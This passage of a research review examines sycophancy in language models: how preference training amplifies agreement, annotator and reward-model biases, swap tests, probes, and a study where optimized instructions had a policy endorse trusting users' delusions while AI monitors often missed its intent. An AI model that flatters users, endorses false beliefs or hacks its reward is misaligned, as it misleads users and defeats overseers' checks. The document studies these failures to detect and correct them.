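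The internal evidence from Gupta and colleagues is more favourable to the continuation explanation, at least for users' suggestions. They tested whether a base model's activations could predict which questions the assistant version would give way on. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.70 when the prompt contained the user's suggestion and 0.54 without it. For five other cues, the averages were 0.54 and 0.52. So the base models contained some trace of the later response to suggestions, but almost none of the response to other cues.

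Evidence from base models is also harder to interpret because developers now mix instructions and assistant-style text into their training data. Huang and Cai (2026, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*) followed 30 model lineages through 741 saved versions. They gave each model a short moral story, wrote its first verdict for it, and had the user disagree. In OLMo-3 7B, disagreement initially raised the probability of a changed verdict by 0.24 more than a neutral remark did. This difference rose to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps after developers introduced data containing instructions, before post-training began. But the first available version of K2-Horizon already tended to change its verdict when the user disagreed, while Apertus showed little of this tendency until it was trained on example conversations.

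Huang and Cai also examined which stories made each model give in to pressure. For six released models, they tried to predict this pattern from earlier versions, after accounting for verdicts that changed without any pressure. Predictions from the version saved after preference optimization removed 85% to 98% of the remaining error, while predictions from the base model removed at most 15%. A general readiness to agree may come from earlier training, but post-training largely determines which stories bring it out.

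How much of a model's agreement with users comes from its base model depends on what researchers count as agreement. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on questions about politics, philosophy and language research. The base models sided with the user's stated views 71% to 72% of the time, and the final models 92% to 94%. About half of the final models' excess over a neutral 50% was therefore already present in the base models. These prompts described the user's background and beliefs, which gives a text predictor plenty of material to continue. In a separate test with requests for advice, the base models already accepted users' questionable premises, but emotional validation rose sharply only when the models learned from example conversations.

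### Whether models represent the user's beliefs

A model could respond to a claim in the prompt by copying its words, by representing what it means, or by representing what the user wants to hear. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* rules out simple copying for the three models it studied. The researchers replaced "I believe the answer is Hydrogen" with a description of the element as "the lightest and most abundant", which shares no words with the answer. They then compared which attention heads, the components that move information between words, had the largest effect on agreement. In Llama-3.1-8B, eight of the top ten were the same as before. The model was therefore using the meaning of the opinion, but it could do that without representing the person who holds it.

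Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that models agree with users' false factual claims in much the same way that they accept information from any source. Removing the weights that supported agreement with users also made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. The researchers then selected weights again, using only prompts in which an outside source made the claim. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with new samples. In a test of four frontier models, the user and a reliable source endorsed different wrong answers. Models that changed their answer usually followed the source, which a policy focused on pleasing the user would not do.

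There is better evidence that emotional validation depends on a model of the user. Cheng and colleagues asked models to rate, for instance, how much a user wanted emotional support, and these ratings correlated at 0.62 with how validating the reply was. They then found directions in the models' activations that predicted the ratings. Strengthening the directions for wanting support or validation made replies more validating, while strengthening those for wanting information or practical help made them less so. The same interventions had only weak effects on agreement with factual errors. They caution that the directions might reflect features of the user's language that accompany the model's assumptions about what the user wants.

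*Social Priors* repeated the correlation test on five versions of a model. In four of them, validation increased with the assumption that the user wanted emotional support. In the fifth, which the researchers had made antisocial, validation increased instead with the assumption that the user was right.

Together, these studies make it likely that a policy can agree with stated factual claims without representing what the evaluator wants, and that validation relies on such a representation more often than agreement does. This is evidence against the claim that every belief exploit requires a sophisticated policy. Agreement is still a belief exploit rather than a surface exploit, because the reward depends on the evaluator's belief, however the policy came to agree.

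The continuation explanation limits which behaviors count as artifacts. If a base model already defers to claims in the prompt, and post-training never strengthens that deference, the deference is a fault but not an artifact of preference training. A model's readiness to abandon an answer when a user objects without giving a reason is more likely to be an artifact, although training on example conversations can produce it before preference training starts.

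### A difference of kind or of degree

If the available information is fixed, a single bonus belongs to one category or the other, because a program either has the information that determines the bonus or lacks it. But a real habit usually earns several bonuses at once. A reply that opens with praise, sounds certain and endorses the user's mistake earns bonuses of both kinds, so habits differ in how much of their reward comes from each.

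The proportions are hard to measure because the parts can interact. Liu and colleagues took directions in reward models' activations that are associated with exploits and split each into a part shared with general style, including elaboration and confidence, and a remainder specific to the exploit. On the targeted flaws, removing only the style part lowered the average share of correct preferences by 0.8 percentage points, and removing only the remainder raised it by 5.3. Removing both parts raised it by 16.7, far more than the sum of the separate effects. A developer who removed only the style part might wrongly conclude that style played no role.

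If the two kinds of exploit differ only in degree, past success in correcting for length is good evidence that similar fixes will work on stock praise, weaker evidence for agreement with a stated opinion, and weaker still for agreement with an opinion the policy has to infer. If they differ in kind, that success gives no direct evidence about the part of the reward that depends on undisclosed beliefs, and more examples of successful length penalties would not change that. In either case, a fix aimed only at preference comparisons may leave in place any tendency to agree that the model learned earlier.

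Even if surface exploits and belief exploits differ in kind, that difference would not determine which are harder to repair. Invented citations can be belief exploits, but searching a legal database can expose a fictitious case. Penalizing all confident wording, which is a surface exploit, would punish correct answers along with wrong ones. To penalize only undeserved confidence or agreement, a developer needs to know which claims are true.

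## How the same training process produces both kinds

The optimization step of preference training responds only to the reward, so one mechanism can make a policy both wordier and more agreeable. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia analyze this mechanism in five theorems. The first three describe how optimization changes the policy for a given reward, and the other two trace the reward back to annotators' choices.

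### How optimization amplifies a habit

Suppose that a user states a false belief, and that 40% of the base policy's responses agree with it while the other 60% correct it. The reward model gives 1 point for agreeing and 0.5 for correcting, and $\beta = 2$. The ideal solution multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$, which is $e^2 \approx 7.39$ for agreement and $e^1 \approx 2.72$ for correction. After rescaling, the share of responses that agree is

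$$\frac{0.4 \times 7.39}{0.4 \times 7.39 + 0.6 \times 2.72} \approx 0.64.$$

Suppose instead that 40% of the responses are longer than 300 words, and that the reward model gives those 1 point and the rest 0.5. By the same calculation, the share of long responses also rises to 64%.

Theorem 1 covers both cases. Let $g(x,y)$ be any bounded measure of a behavior, such as 1 for a response over 300 words and 0 for a shorter one. Then

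$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base policy's responses. Optimization increases a behavior exactly when the behavior is positively correlated with the exponentiated reward. In the example, the covariance is 1.12 and $Z$ is 4.59, which gives the rise of 24 percentage points.

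For a behavior that a response either has or lacks, the covariance equals $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$, where $p$ is the share of base responses with the behavior, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{\beta r}$ with and without it. Shapira and colleagues infer that a base policy confident in its own knowledge is nearly immune, because $p(1-p)$ is close to zero. But its immunity also depends on how hard developers optimize. If only 1% of base responses agree with the user, the rewards above raise the share to 2.7% with $\beta = 2$, but to 60% with $\beta = 10$.

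Theorem 2 covers weak optimization, where $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$. Whether a behavior becomes more common then depends only on whether responses with it have a higher average reward than responses without it. Under stronger optimization, rare responses with very high rewards can reverse the direction. Suppose that agreeing always earns 1 point, while correcting earns 0 points 90% of the time and 3 points 10% of the time. Agreement has the higher average reward, and with $\beta = 0.5$ its share of responses rises from 40% to 45%. With $\beta = 2$, its share falls to 11% despite the higher average, because the policy concentrates on the few excellent corrections.

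Theorem 3 gives the corresponding result for best-of-N selection:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big),$$

where $U$ is the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than the one in question. Only the ranking matters here. If every agreeing response outranks every correcting one, best-of-4 raises agreement from 40% to 87%, whether the lead is half a point or a hundredth of a point. Training with $\beta = 2$ on a lead of a hundredth would raise it only to 40.5%.

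### From annotators' choices to the reward

The reward model learns its scores from comparisons, and only comparisons between an agreeing response $y_1$ and a correcting response $y_0$ can separate the two groups. Shapira and colleagues summarize the annotators' bias on a prompt as the average log-odds of choosing agreement in such pairs:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1)}\right].$$

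Theorem 4 assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes the annotators' choices exactly, that data are unlimited, and that the reward model can give any response any score. Under these assumptions, the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting equals $B(x)$, so agreeing earns more if and only if $B(x)$ is positive. If annotators choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in every pair of one agreeing and one correcting response, the difference is $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ points. With $\beta = 2$, that difference raises agreement from 40% to 60%. The same proof holds if "agreeing" and "correcting" are replaced with "long" and "short".

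Balancing the opinions in a dataset does not remove annotators' bias towards responses that agree with the user. For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of prompts from users who support gun control and users who oppose it. If annotators choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in both groups, their choices have no political slant overall, but they still train the reward model to favour agreement.

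Agreement can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward, because a few large losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose that 90% of agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but its average reward is about 0.09 points lower. The average determines whether agreement becomes more or less common only when optimization is weak. With $\beta = 1$, agreement in this example still rises from 40% to 47%, because the policy can drop the bad responses and keep the good ones.

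Theorem 5 relaxes the assumption that the Bradley–Terry model fits. If the true and fitted probabilities for these pairs all lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and differ by $\varepsilon$ on average, then the reward lead for agreement is at least

$$B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and an average error of two percentage points, the subtracted term is 0.22, so a bias of 0.41 guarantees a lead of at least 0.18. An error of five points would remove the guarantee. Shapira and colleagues construct such a failure from four responses with circular preferences, like those in rock, paper, scissors. The annotators' bias in their example is +0.32, but the best-fitting reward model scores agreement 0.07 points lower on average.

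The mechanism does not extend to every belief exploit. The reward in these theorems depends only on the prompt and the response, so when a private belief varies between annotators, a reward model can learn only the average effect of matching it. Preference training can thus amplify shared errors and agreement with stated or implied beliefs, but opposing private beliefs tend to cancel.

### Testing the prediction

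Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first answer. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and suggests that it can. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

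Agreeing responses scored higher on average than corrective ones on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This was slightly more common when the user challenged an earlier answer, and about equally common in all three reward models. On most prompts the corrective responses scored higher, so the theory predicts that optimization would reduce sycophancy there.

The researchers tested that prediction with best-of-N selection on responses from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive tilt and fell on those with a negative one. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because the reward model that measured the tilt also selected the responses. The result still shows that the tilt carries over from responses written to specification to those a model gives by itself.

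The size of the tilt is less certain, because the two sets of instructions may have changed other features of the responses besides agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that supportive responses may also be more encouraging or assertive, and they did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Part of the apparent reward for agreement could therefore come from surface exploits. One of their sample prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so a response that agrees does not confirm a false belief.

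Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed amplification during training. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy, and had a language model write a grading rubric for each. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They paired each rubric with one that favoured the opposite value, then trained a small Llama model separately on each of the 40 rubrics. The average gap in inappropriate agreement between the paired models was 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps, 1.1 after 250, and 3.0 after 1,000. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions, as one would expect from the theorems when nothing links the values to agreement.

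Sources disagree about how much ordinary preference training increases sycophancy. OpenAI partly blamed an overly agreeable GPT-4o update on giving short-term feedback too much weight. Yang and colleagues found modest and inconsistent effects in three open models, which they tested on three benchmarks before and after the preference stage. Sycophancy rose in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Tülu 3 sided with users' opinions more often afterwards (92.0%, up from 84.8%) but abandoned correct answers less often (45.1%, down from 50.9%). In every case, the score after training only on example conversations was already at least 92% of the score after the preference stage. Yao and colleagues cite another study in which giving in to challenges increased mainly at the preference stage. The theorems are compatible with all these results because they give the conditions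 for an increase without implying that a particular dataset meets them.

### What annotators rewarded in early data

The regression by Sharma and colleagues was an early attempt to find the bias in human choices. It used the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022 and modelled the probability that annotators prefer response A to response B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big).$$

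Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. The size of the feature's effect is $\alpha_i$. The researchers reported a combined effect for matching beliefs the user stated or implied, because the data could not reliably separate the two cases.

In the published chart, matching the user's beliefs ranks first, followed by an authoritative tone, empathy, relevance and truthfulness. Matching the user's writing style ranks eighth, and good structure ranks lower. In some of the robustness checks, an authoritative tone ranked above matching beliefs. The same annotators therefore rewarded a possible belief exploit and a possible surface exploit to a similar degree.

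The largest effects are about six percentage points, so a response with the feature wins 56% of the time when all else is equal. That corresponds to a reward lead of 0.24 points, enough to raise a behavior's frequency from 40% to 69% with $\beta = 5$. But when the user is wrong, a response that endorses the false belief gains credit for agreement and loses credit for truthfulness, and in an additive model these partly cancel.

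That may be why optimization had mixed effects in the same study. Sharma and colleagues used the preference model behind Claude 2 to select the best of up to 32 responses. This reduced two of three measures of sycophancy, including how often the model repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model repeated such mistakes more often and slanted its feedback more toward what the user liked. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the preference model was not its only source.

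More recent data suggest that many annotators reward agreement because the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when users' factual claims were valid, annotators preferred validating responses by 14.5 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. These choices are reasonable, but the researchers point out that a model could still learn from them to associate reward with agreement in general.

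Suppose users are right in 80% of prompts, and annotators choose the agreeing response 90% of the time when the user is right and 10% of the time when the user is wrong. Agreement then wins 74% of all comparisons. A reward model that could not tell true claims from false ones would give every agreeing response about one extra point, including responses to false claims, even though the annotators chose correctly 90% of the time on both kinds of prompt. Theorem 4 rules this out by assuming that the reward model can fit each prompt separately. Length bias can arise the same way if longer answers usually contain more information.

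### Five features compared with human votes

Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated the features that such data mix together. They studied length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, using 100 queries for each. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two versions, so both had been rewritten and differed mainly in the feature. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. The judges were crowd-workers, except for vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because the questions were technical.

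They then recorded how often a model preferred the exaggerated version, and how often its choice differed from the human majority's, which they call miscalibration. The four reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. The models preferred the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. They preferred the vague version about 61% of the time. On both jargon and vagueness, the models' choices differed from the human majority's in more than half the pairs.

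The reward models showed no such excess for sycophancy. Both they and people chose the more agreeable version about half the time. The three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75–85% of the time.

Reward models and people favoured agreement at similar rates, but often on different queries. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority in 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs, not far below the 50% expected from random choice. The result is also limited in what it can show about false beliefs, because the queries expressed opinions, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and many such questions have no correct answer.

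The jargon results suggest how reward models come to overvalue a feature. In the reward models' training data, annotators chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one response had it, but people mostly rejected jargon in pairs that isolated it. A likely explanation is that jargon often accompanies expertise in ordinary responses, and the reward models learned to favor jargon because annotators liked the expertise. Across the five features, the exaggerated feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices in the controlled pairs and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

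Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct this by retraining. They took comparisons in which neither response showed the feature, added it to the rejected response, and trained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed almost the same. The changes in percentage points were:

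| Feature | Preference for exaggerated version | Miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The average improvement comes entirely from vagueness and jargon. The researchers attribute the rise for sycophancy to overcorrection, since the agreeable version was always marked as worse in the new pairs. The interval for sycophancy includes zero, so the data do not establish that retraining made matters worse there. They also do not establish an improvement for length.

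### Errors of the reward model and errors in the labels

These results suggest a distinction between two sources of bias. A reward model can misrepresent what annotators prefer, or it can represent faithfully a preference that is itself mistaken. If "lead" means the extra score for a response with some feature, then

$$\text{lead}_{\text{model}} - \text{lead}_{\text{quality}} = (\text{lead}_{\text{model}} - \text{lead}_{\text{human}}) + (\text{lead}_{\text{human}} - \text{lead}_{\text{quality}}).$$

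The first difference on the right is the reward model's error, and the second is the error in the labels. Human votes on controlled pairs reveal the first error, as they did for jargon, but not the second, because a reward model that perfectly matched mistaken annotators would have zero miscalibration.

This distinction differs from the one between surface exploits and belief exploits. The AI judges preferred agreement far more than humans did, so ordinary votes can reveal that preference even though it concerns beliefs. The annotators in the early Anthropic data rated responses higher for an authoritative tone when truthfulness was held fixed, so a surface exploit may come from the labels.

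Some agreement with false claims probably comes from the reward model's limitations. When Fein and colleagues tested reward models on wrong suggestions from users, a Skywork-Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters favored agreeing with the user in 34% to 60% of cases across four benchmarks, and one with 8 billion did so in 20% to 37%. If the two were trained on similar labels, the labels cannot explain the difference. But a larger reward model does not always help, since the tilt toward agreement that Shapira and colleagues measured was about equally common in models of very different sizes.

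Sharma and colleagues provide better evidence of errors in the labels. They collected 266 misconceptions and generated persuasive responses endorsing each one, choosing the best of 4,096 attempts. The Claude 2 preference model scored these above a bare correction 95% of the time, though much of that result may reflect style, because the correction gave no explanation. When the truthful response explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time.

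The researchers then showed each pair of persuasive and explained responses to five crowd-workers who could not look anything up. The workers tended to prefer the truthful response, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had not written the prompts, so they were not defending views they had expressed there. They most likely made mistakes because they could not tell which response was true.

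More votes help only when errors are independent and most annotators are right. If each of five annotators has a 30% chance of choosing the wrong response, the majority chooses it 16% of the time. If a convincing falsehood raises each annotator's chance of error to 70%, the majority is wrong 84% of the time, and a larger panel would do worse. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that annotators who work under the same conditions may develop the same biases, so quality control that discards labels on which they disagree leaves the shared bias in place.

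The distinction also helps explain why some past fixes worked. Developers could use human judgment to correct reward models that favored padded answers, because people who compared padded answers with concise ones mostly preferred the concise ones. The same procedure would fail for a misconception that most annotators hold, because it would teach the error again.

### When users rate answers to their own prompts

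Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards become more sycophantic when users rate answers to their own prompts, because errors in the labels should depend on who does the labelling. A user who states a false belief in a prompt will usually hold it, whereas an independent rater may not.

In the earlier worked example, an answer earns 1 point for being correct and 1.2 for matching the evaluator's belief. Suppose a user believes B when the truth is A, and compares two short answers. The wrong answer scores 1.2 and the correct one 1.0, so under the Bradley–Terry model the user chooses the wrong answer 55% of the time. If independent raters judge the same pair instead, they choose the wrong answer 19% of the time on average when 20% of them believe B, and 46% of the time when 80% do. Independent rating should therefore help most with rare mistakes and least with common ones.

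The example covers only agreement with the rater's own views. A rater who favours agreement out of kindness might do so no matter who wrote the prompt. To test the conjecture directly, researchers could show the same pairs of responses to the people who wrote the prompts and to strangers, and record what each rater believed beforehand.

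## Detecting surface features and agreement with stated beliefs

Researchers can easily count words, so they can correct for length even in votes that people have already cast. Agreement with a stated belief is slightly harder to detect because a program has to compare the response with the prompt. But a researcher can test for this by adding the belief to the prompt and checking whether the answer changes.

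### Controlling for style in human votes

Chatbot Arena ranks models with a Bradley–Terry regression that gives each model a strength $\beta$. The method in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran the site, adds measures of style:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big).$$

The features are length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, $z_k$ is the difference between the two responses divided by their total, then normalized so that the coefficients $\gamma_k$ are comparable. Dividing by the total makes the difference relative, so before normalization, a lead of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) counts as 0.33 between responses of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 between responses of 520 and 500.

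Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between equally strong models, a lead of one unit in normalized length therefore raises the longer response's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists came from their appearing in longer responses. When LMSYS controlled for all four features, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

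Counting tokens measures length exactly, but it does not show how much of the reward is undeserved. As LMSYS acknowledges, a response that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better, and the regression would attribute some of its higher quality to length.

In 2025 Arena, as the site now calls itself, extended the method to emoji and sentiment. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the responses by tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Positive tone still had a strong effect when Arena dropped the formatting features from the regression. With the new controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

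Arena told the classifier to ignore the user's messages, so the classifier can measure cheerfulness but not agreement with the user. If a user claims that the moon landing was staged, a confirmation and a correction both count as very positive if they are equally cheerful. The labels also don't show whether a tone suits the request. Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and Arena says this is probably because some users had asked the model to insult them as a joke.

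The method could also control for agreement. A classifier given the user's message could score how strongly each response endorses the user's claim, and the regression could control for that score as it does for length. But the score's coefficient would combine undeserved credit for agreement with deserved credit for agreeing with users who are right. An experiment that changes the user's stated belief can separate the two.

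### Changing the user's stated belief

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked models questions about mathematics and medicine and then disputed the answers. Their rebuttals began with a plain contradiction, then added a claim of expertise, a justification and an invented citation, one at a time. Models changed a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5% of cases, which they call progressive sycophancy, and a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7%, which they call regressive sycophancy.

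Three quarters of the changes were therefore improvements. *FIGS* (2026), a later benchmark, criticizes *SycEval* for adding the two rates, because this makes a model look sycophantic when it corrects a mistake after a valid challenge. Yang and colleagues used only the regressive rate for this reason.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad judge a model's change of answer by the evidence it had at the time, regardless of which answer is correct. On their view, a model that drops a wrong answer merely because the user asserts another has given the user too much weight, even if the user is right. It may be reasonable, though, for a model to follow a credible source that turns out to be wrong. This makes the invented citations in *SycEval* a hard case, because a model that cannot look them up has some reason to believe them.

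A test that varies only the user's belief can make a stubborn model appear to have good judgment. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad measured how often models adopted an answer that the user endorsed, using correct suggestions for half the questions and incorrect ones for the rest. Claude Opus 5 did so 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When a credible source made the same suggestions, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was much less sycophantic, but it was also much less likely to adopt a credible source's answer, and it distinguished less between the user and the source (6 percentage points, against 20 for Sonnet 5). Adding a credible source to a test of this kind takes little extra work.

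### How the wording of a belief changes the result

In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) ran a swap test on 106 models for about a dollar per model. Each prompt required a yes or no answer about one of 20 personal decisions between two defensible options, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow. Parikh asked about both options for each decision, so a model's own preference between them cancelled out.

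Stating a preference had a nearly universal effect. Compared with "Is Luna the better choice?", adding "I've settled on Luna" raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average, and it did so in 105 of the 106 models. Parikh also implied the preference with a tag, as in "Luna is the better choice, right?", or a more tentative "maybe?". The shares of "yes" answers were:

| Model | Neutral question | "…, right?" | "…, maybe?" |
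|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 18% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 30% | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61% | 42% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 35% | 32% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46% | 50% | 79% |
| Average of all 106 | 48% | 41% | 68% |

In five of six model families, adding the tag "right?" raised agreement or left it about the same in the oldest models and lowered it in the newest. The models that agreed less often when the user added the tag still agreed more often when the user stated the same preference directly. For GPT-5.6 Luna, agreement fell 28 points with the tag and rose 48 points with the direct statement. Parikh concludes that these models respond to how the sentence is constructed, and warns that a fixed test for sycophancy will "read as cured" on models that developers have trained against similar wording.

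The choice of neutral question can also change the result. When Parikh asked "Should I go with Luna?" instead, models said yes to the neutral version 71% of the time, and adding "right?" lowered agreement by 17 points. When the question named both cats, models said yes 31% of the time, and "right?" lowered agreement by only 1.4 points. The gap between "maybe?" and "right?" was more stable, at 21 to 30 points in all three versions. Part of the older models' agreement was a habit of answering "yes", since it shrank when Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with letters. That habit would be a surface feature, although the first test measured it as agreement.

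Parikh also followed four open models through training. None of the base models agreed noticeably more with "maybe?" than with "right?", but all the final versions did, by 10 to 28 points. Post-training therefore introduced this sensitivity to the user's tone.

Wording affects answers to factual questions differently. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested 14 models with 21 ways of presenting a user's claim, and all were susceptible to users' opinions. Confident claims had one of the largest effects, whereas in Parikh's test the more tentative tag won more agreement. One possible reason is that a user's confidence is some evidence about a fact but little evidence about whether a cat should be called Luna. The study also found that larger models resisted wrong opinions better but were not always better at recovering from their own errors, so a single rate of changed answers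 would not capture both abilities.

An assistant may also find the user's belief in its stored memory rather than in the question. *PersistBench* (2026) reports that when a belief was explicit in memory, models endorsed it in 92.4% of test cases. Failure rates fell substantially when the researchers turned the memory off. A monitor that read only the latest question would miss the belief, but a developer who can edit the memory can run a swap test on it as easily as on a prompt.

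### Looking for agreement inside the model

Researchers can also look for sycophancy in the policy's internal activations. A policy can write long answers for everyone without any information about the user, but to tailor its answers to different users, it needs some representation of what they believe or want. Researchers can look for that representation, so exploits that depend on beliefs could be easier to detect. This should help more with emotional validation than with agreement with factual claims, which seems to rely less on a model of the user.

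Researchers usually detect sycophancy with a linear probe, which takes a vector of activations $h$ and estimates the probability of sycophancy as $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$. They fit $w$ and $b$ to examples they have labelled as sycophantic or not. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) fits separate probes to different layers and attention heads to find which ones best predict a change from a correct answer to an incorrect one.

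Such probes work well on the kind of sycophancy they were trained on. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports scores above 0.90 for probes of factual and opinion sycophancy in two open models. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random sycophantic example above a random non-sycophantic one, so guessing would give 0.5. When the researchers applied each probe to the other kind of sycophancy, its score fell by only 0.06 or 0.07 in Gemma 3 12B, but by 0.22 to 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on both kinds did at least as well as probes trained on one. Developers can therefore manage poor transfer by collecting training examples of the kinds they know about, but it remains a problem for kinds that nobody has thought of.

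Probes can also measure how strongly a model favors the user's answer before it gives its own. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used activations at the end of each sentence of a model's reasoning to predict the log ratio between the probabilities of the correct answer and the user's wrong one. The predictions explained 74% of the variance in the best case and 48% in the smallest model. The signal was much weaker in a Falcon model, and the researchers suggest that this model's sycophancy may depend mainly on particular words.

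A probe for sycophancy can score well by recognizing only that the prompt contains an opinion. *THESIS-MoE* controls for this by testing four versions of each question, with and without the user's opinion and with an answer that matches or opposes it. A signal that marks only the presence of an opinion would appear with both answers, while a signal of agreement would appear only with the matching one.

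Probes are also less reliable under new conditions. When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested unfamiliar questions, phrasings and forms of pressure, the effects of their method, which removes selected weights, carried over more reliably than the probes did.

A different kind of probe detects what the model assumes about the user. Cheng and colleagues trained such probes on assumptions that models had put into words, where "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase. They also found that people expect more objective and informative answers from an AI than from another person asked the same question, so a model that assumes its users want reassurance will often be wrong. A probe could detect this assumption even when the user has stated no belief.

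However, further training can change which assumption correlates with validation. A monitor that tracked only the assumed desire for support would have been useless on the antisocial model in *Social Priors*, where that assumption had a correlation of −0.02 with validation.

Probes for agreement with false claims are also limited by their labels. Researchers need examples in which they know the user is wrong, so they cannot label errors they share with the user.

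### Reading the strategy in an optimized prompt

Reinforcement learning stores what a policy learns in its weights, which people cannot read directly. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) kept the weights fixed and had a second language model rewrite the policy's instructions to raise its reward. In each round, the second model received ten of the policy's responses with their scores, then proposed new instructions. If these raised the average score on the same tasks, they became candidates for further revision. For comparison, the researchers trained the same policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reinforcement learning.

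One of their three tasks, Targeted Sycophancy, rewards agreement with only some users. Each prompt contains a question based on a delusion, such as the idea that streetlights are watching the user, and summaries of the user's earlier conversations. One summary shows whether the user trusts AI blindly or checks what it says. The policy earns reward for endorsing the delusion if the user is trusting, and for offering empathy, facts and a realistic explanation if the user is skeptical.

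The highest-scoring instructions described this strategy openly. They told the policy to classify each user as "The Believer" or "The Skeptic", tell believers that their intuition was correct, and tell skeptics that no credible evidence supported the idea. With these instructions, the policy endorsed the delusions of trusting users 92% of the time. A developer could see the problem by reading the instructions, without a probe or swap test.

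The reasoning of policies trained with reinforcement learning was less revealing. Among policies that endorsed trusting users' delusions at least 80% of the time, an AI monitor found a stated intention to agree for reasons other than truth in 45% of the cases where they endorsed this. The researchers estimate that a different monitor would have found it in about 75%. The optimized instructions revealed the strategy more consistently. Of the 36 sets of instructions that the monitor flagged, 94% did make the policy endorse delusions at least 20% of the time.

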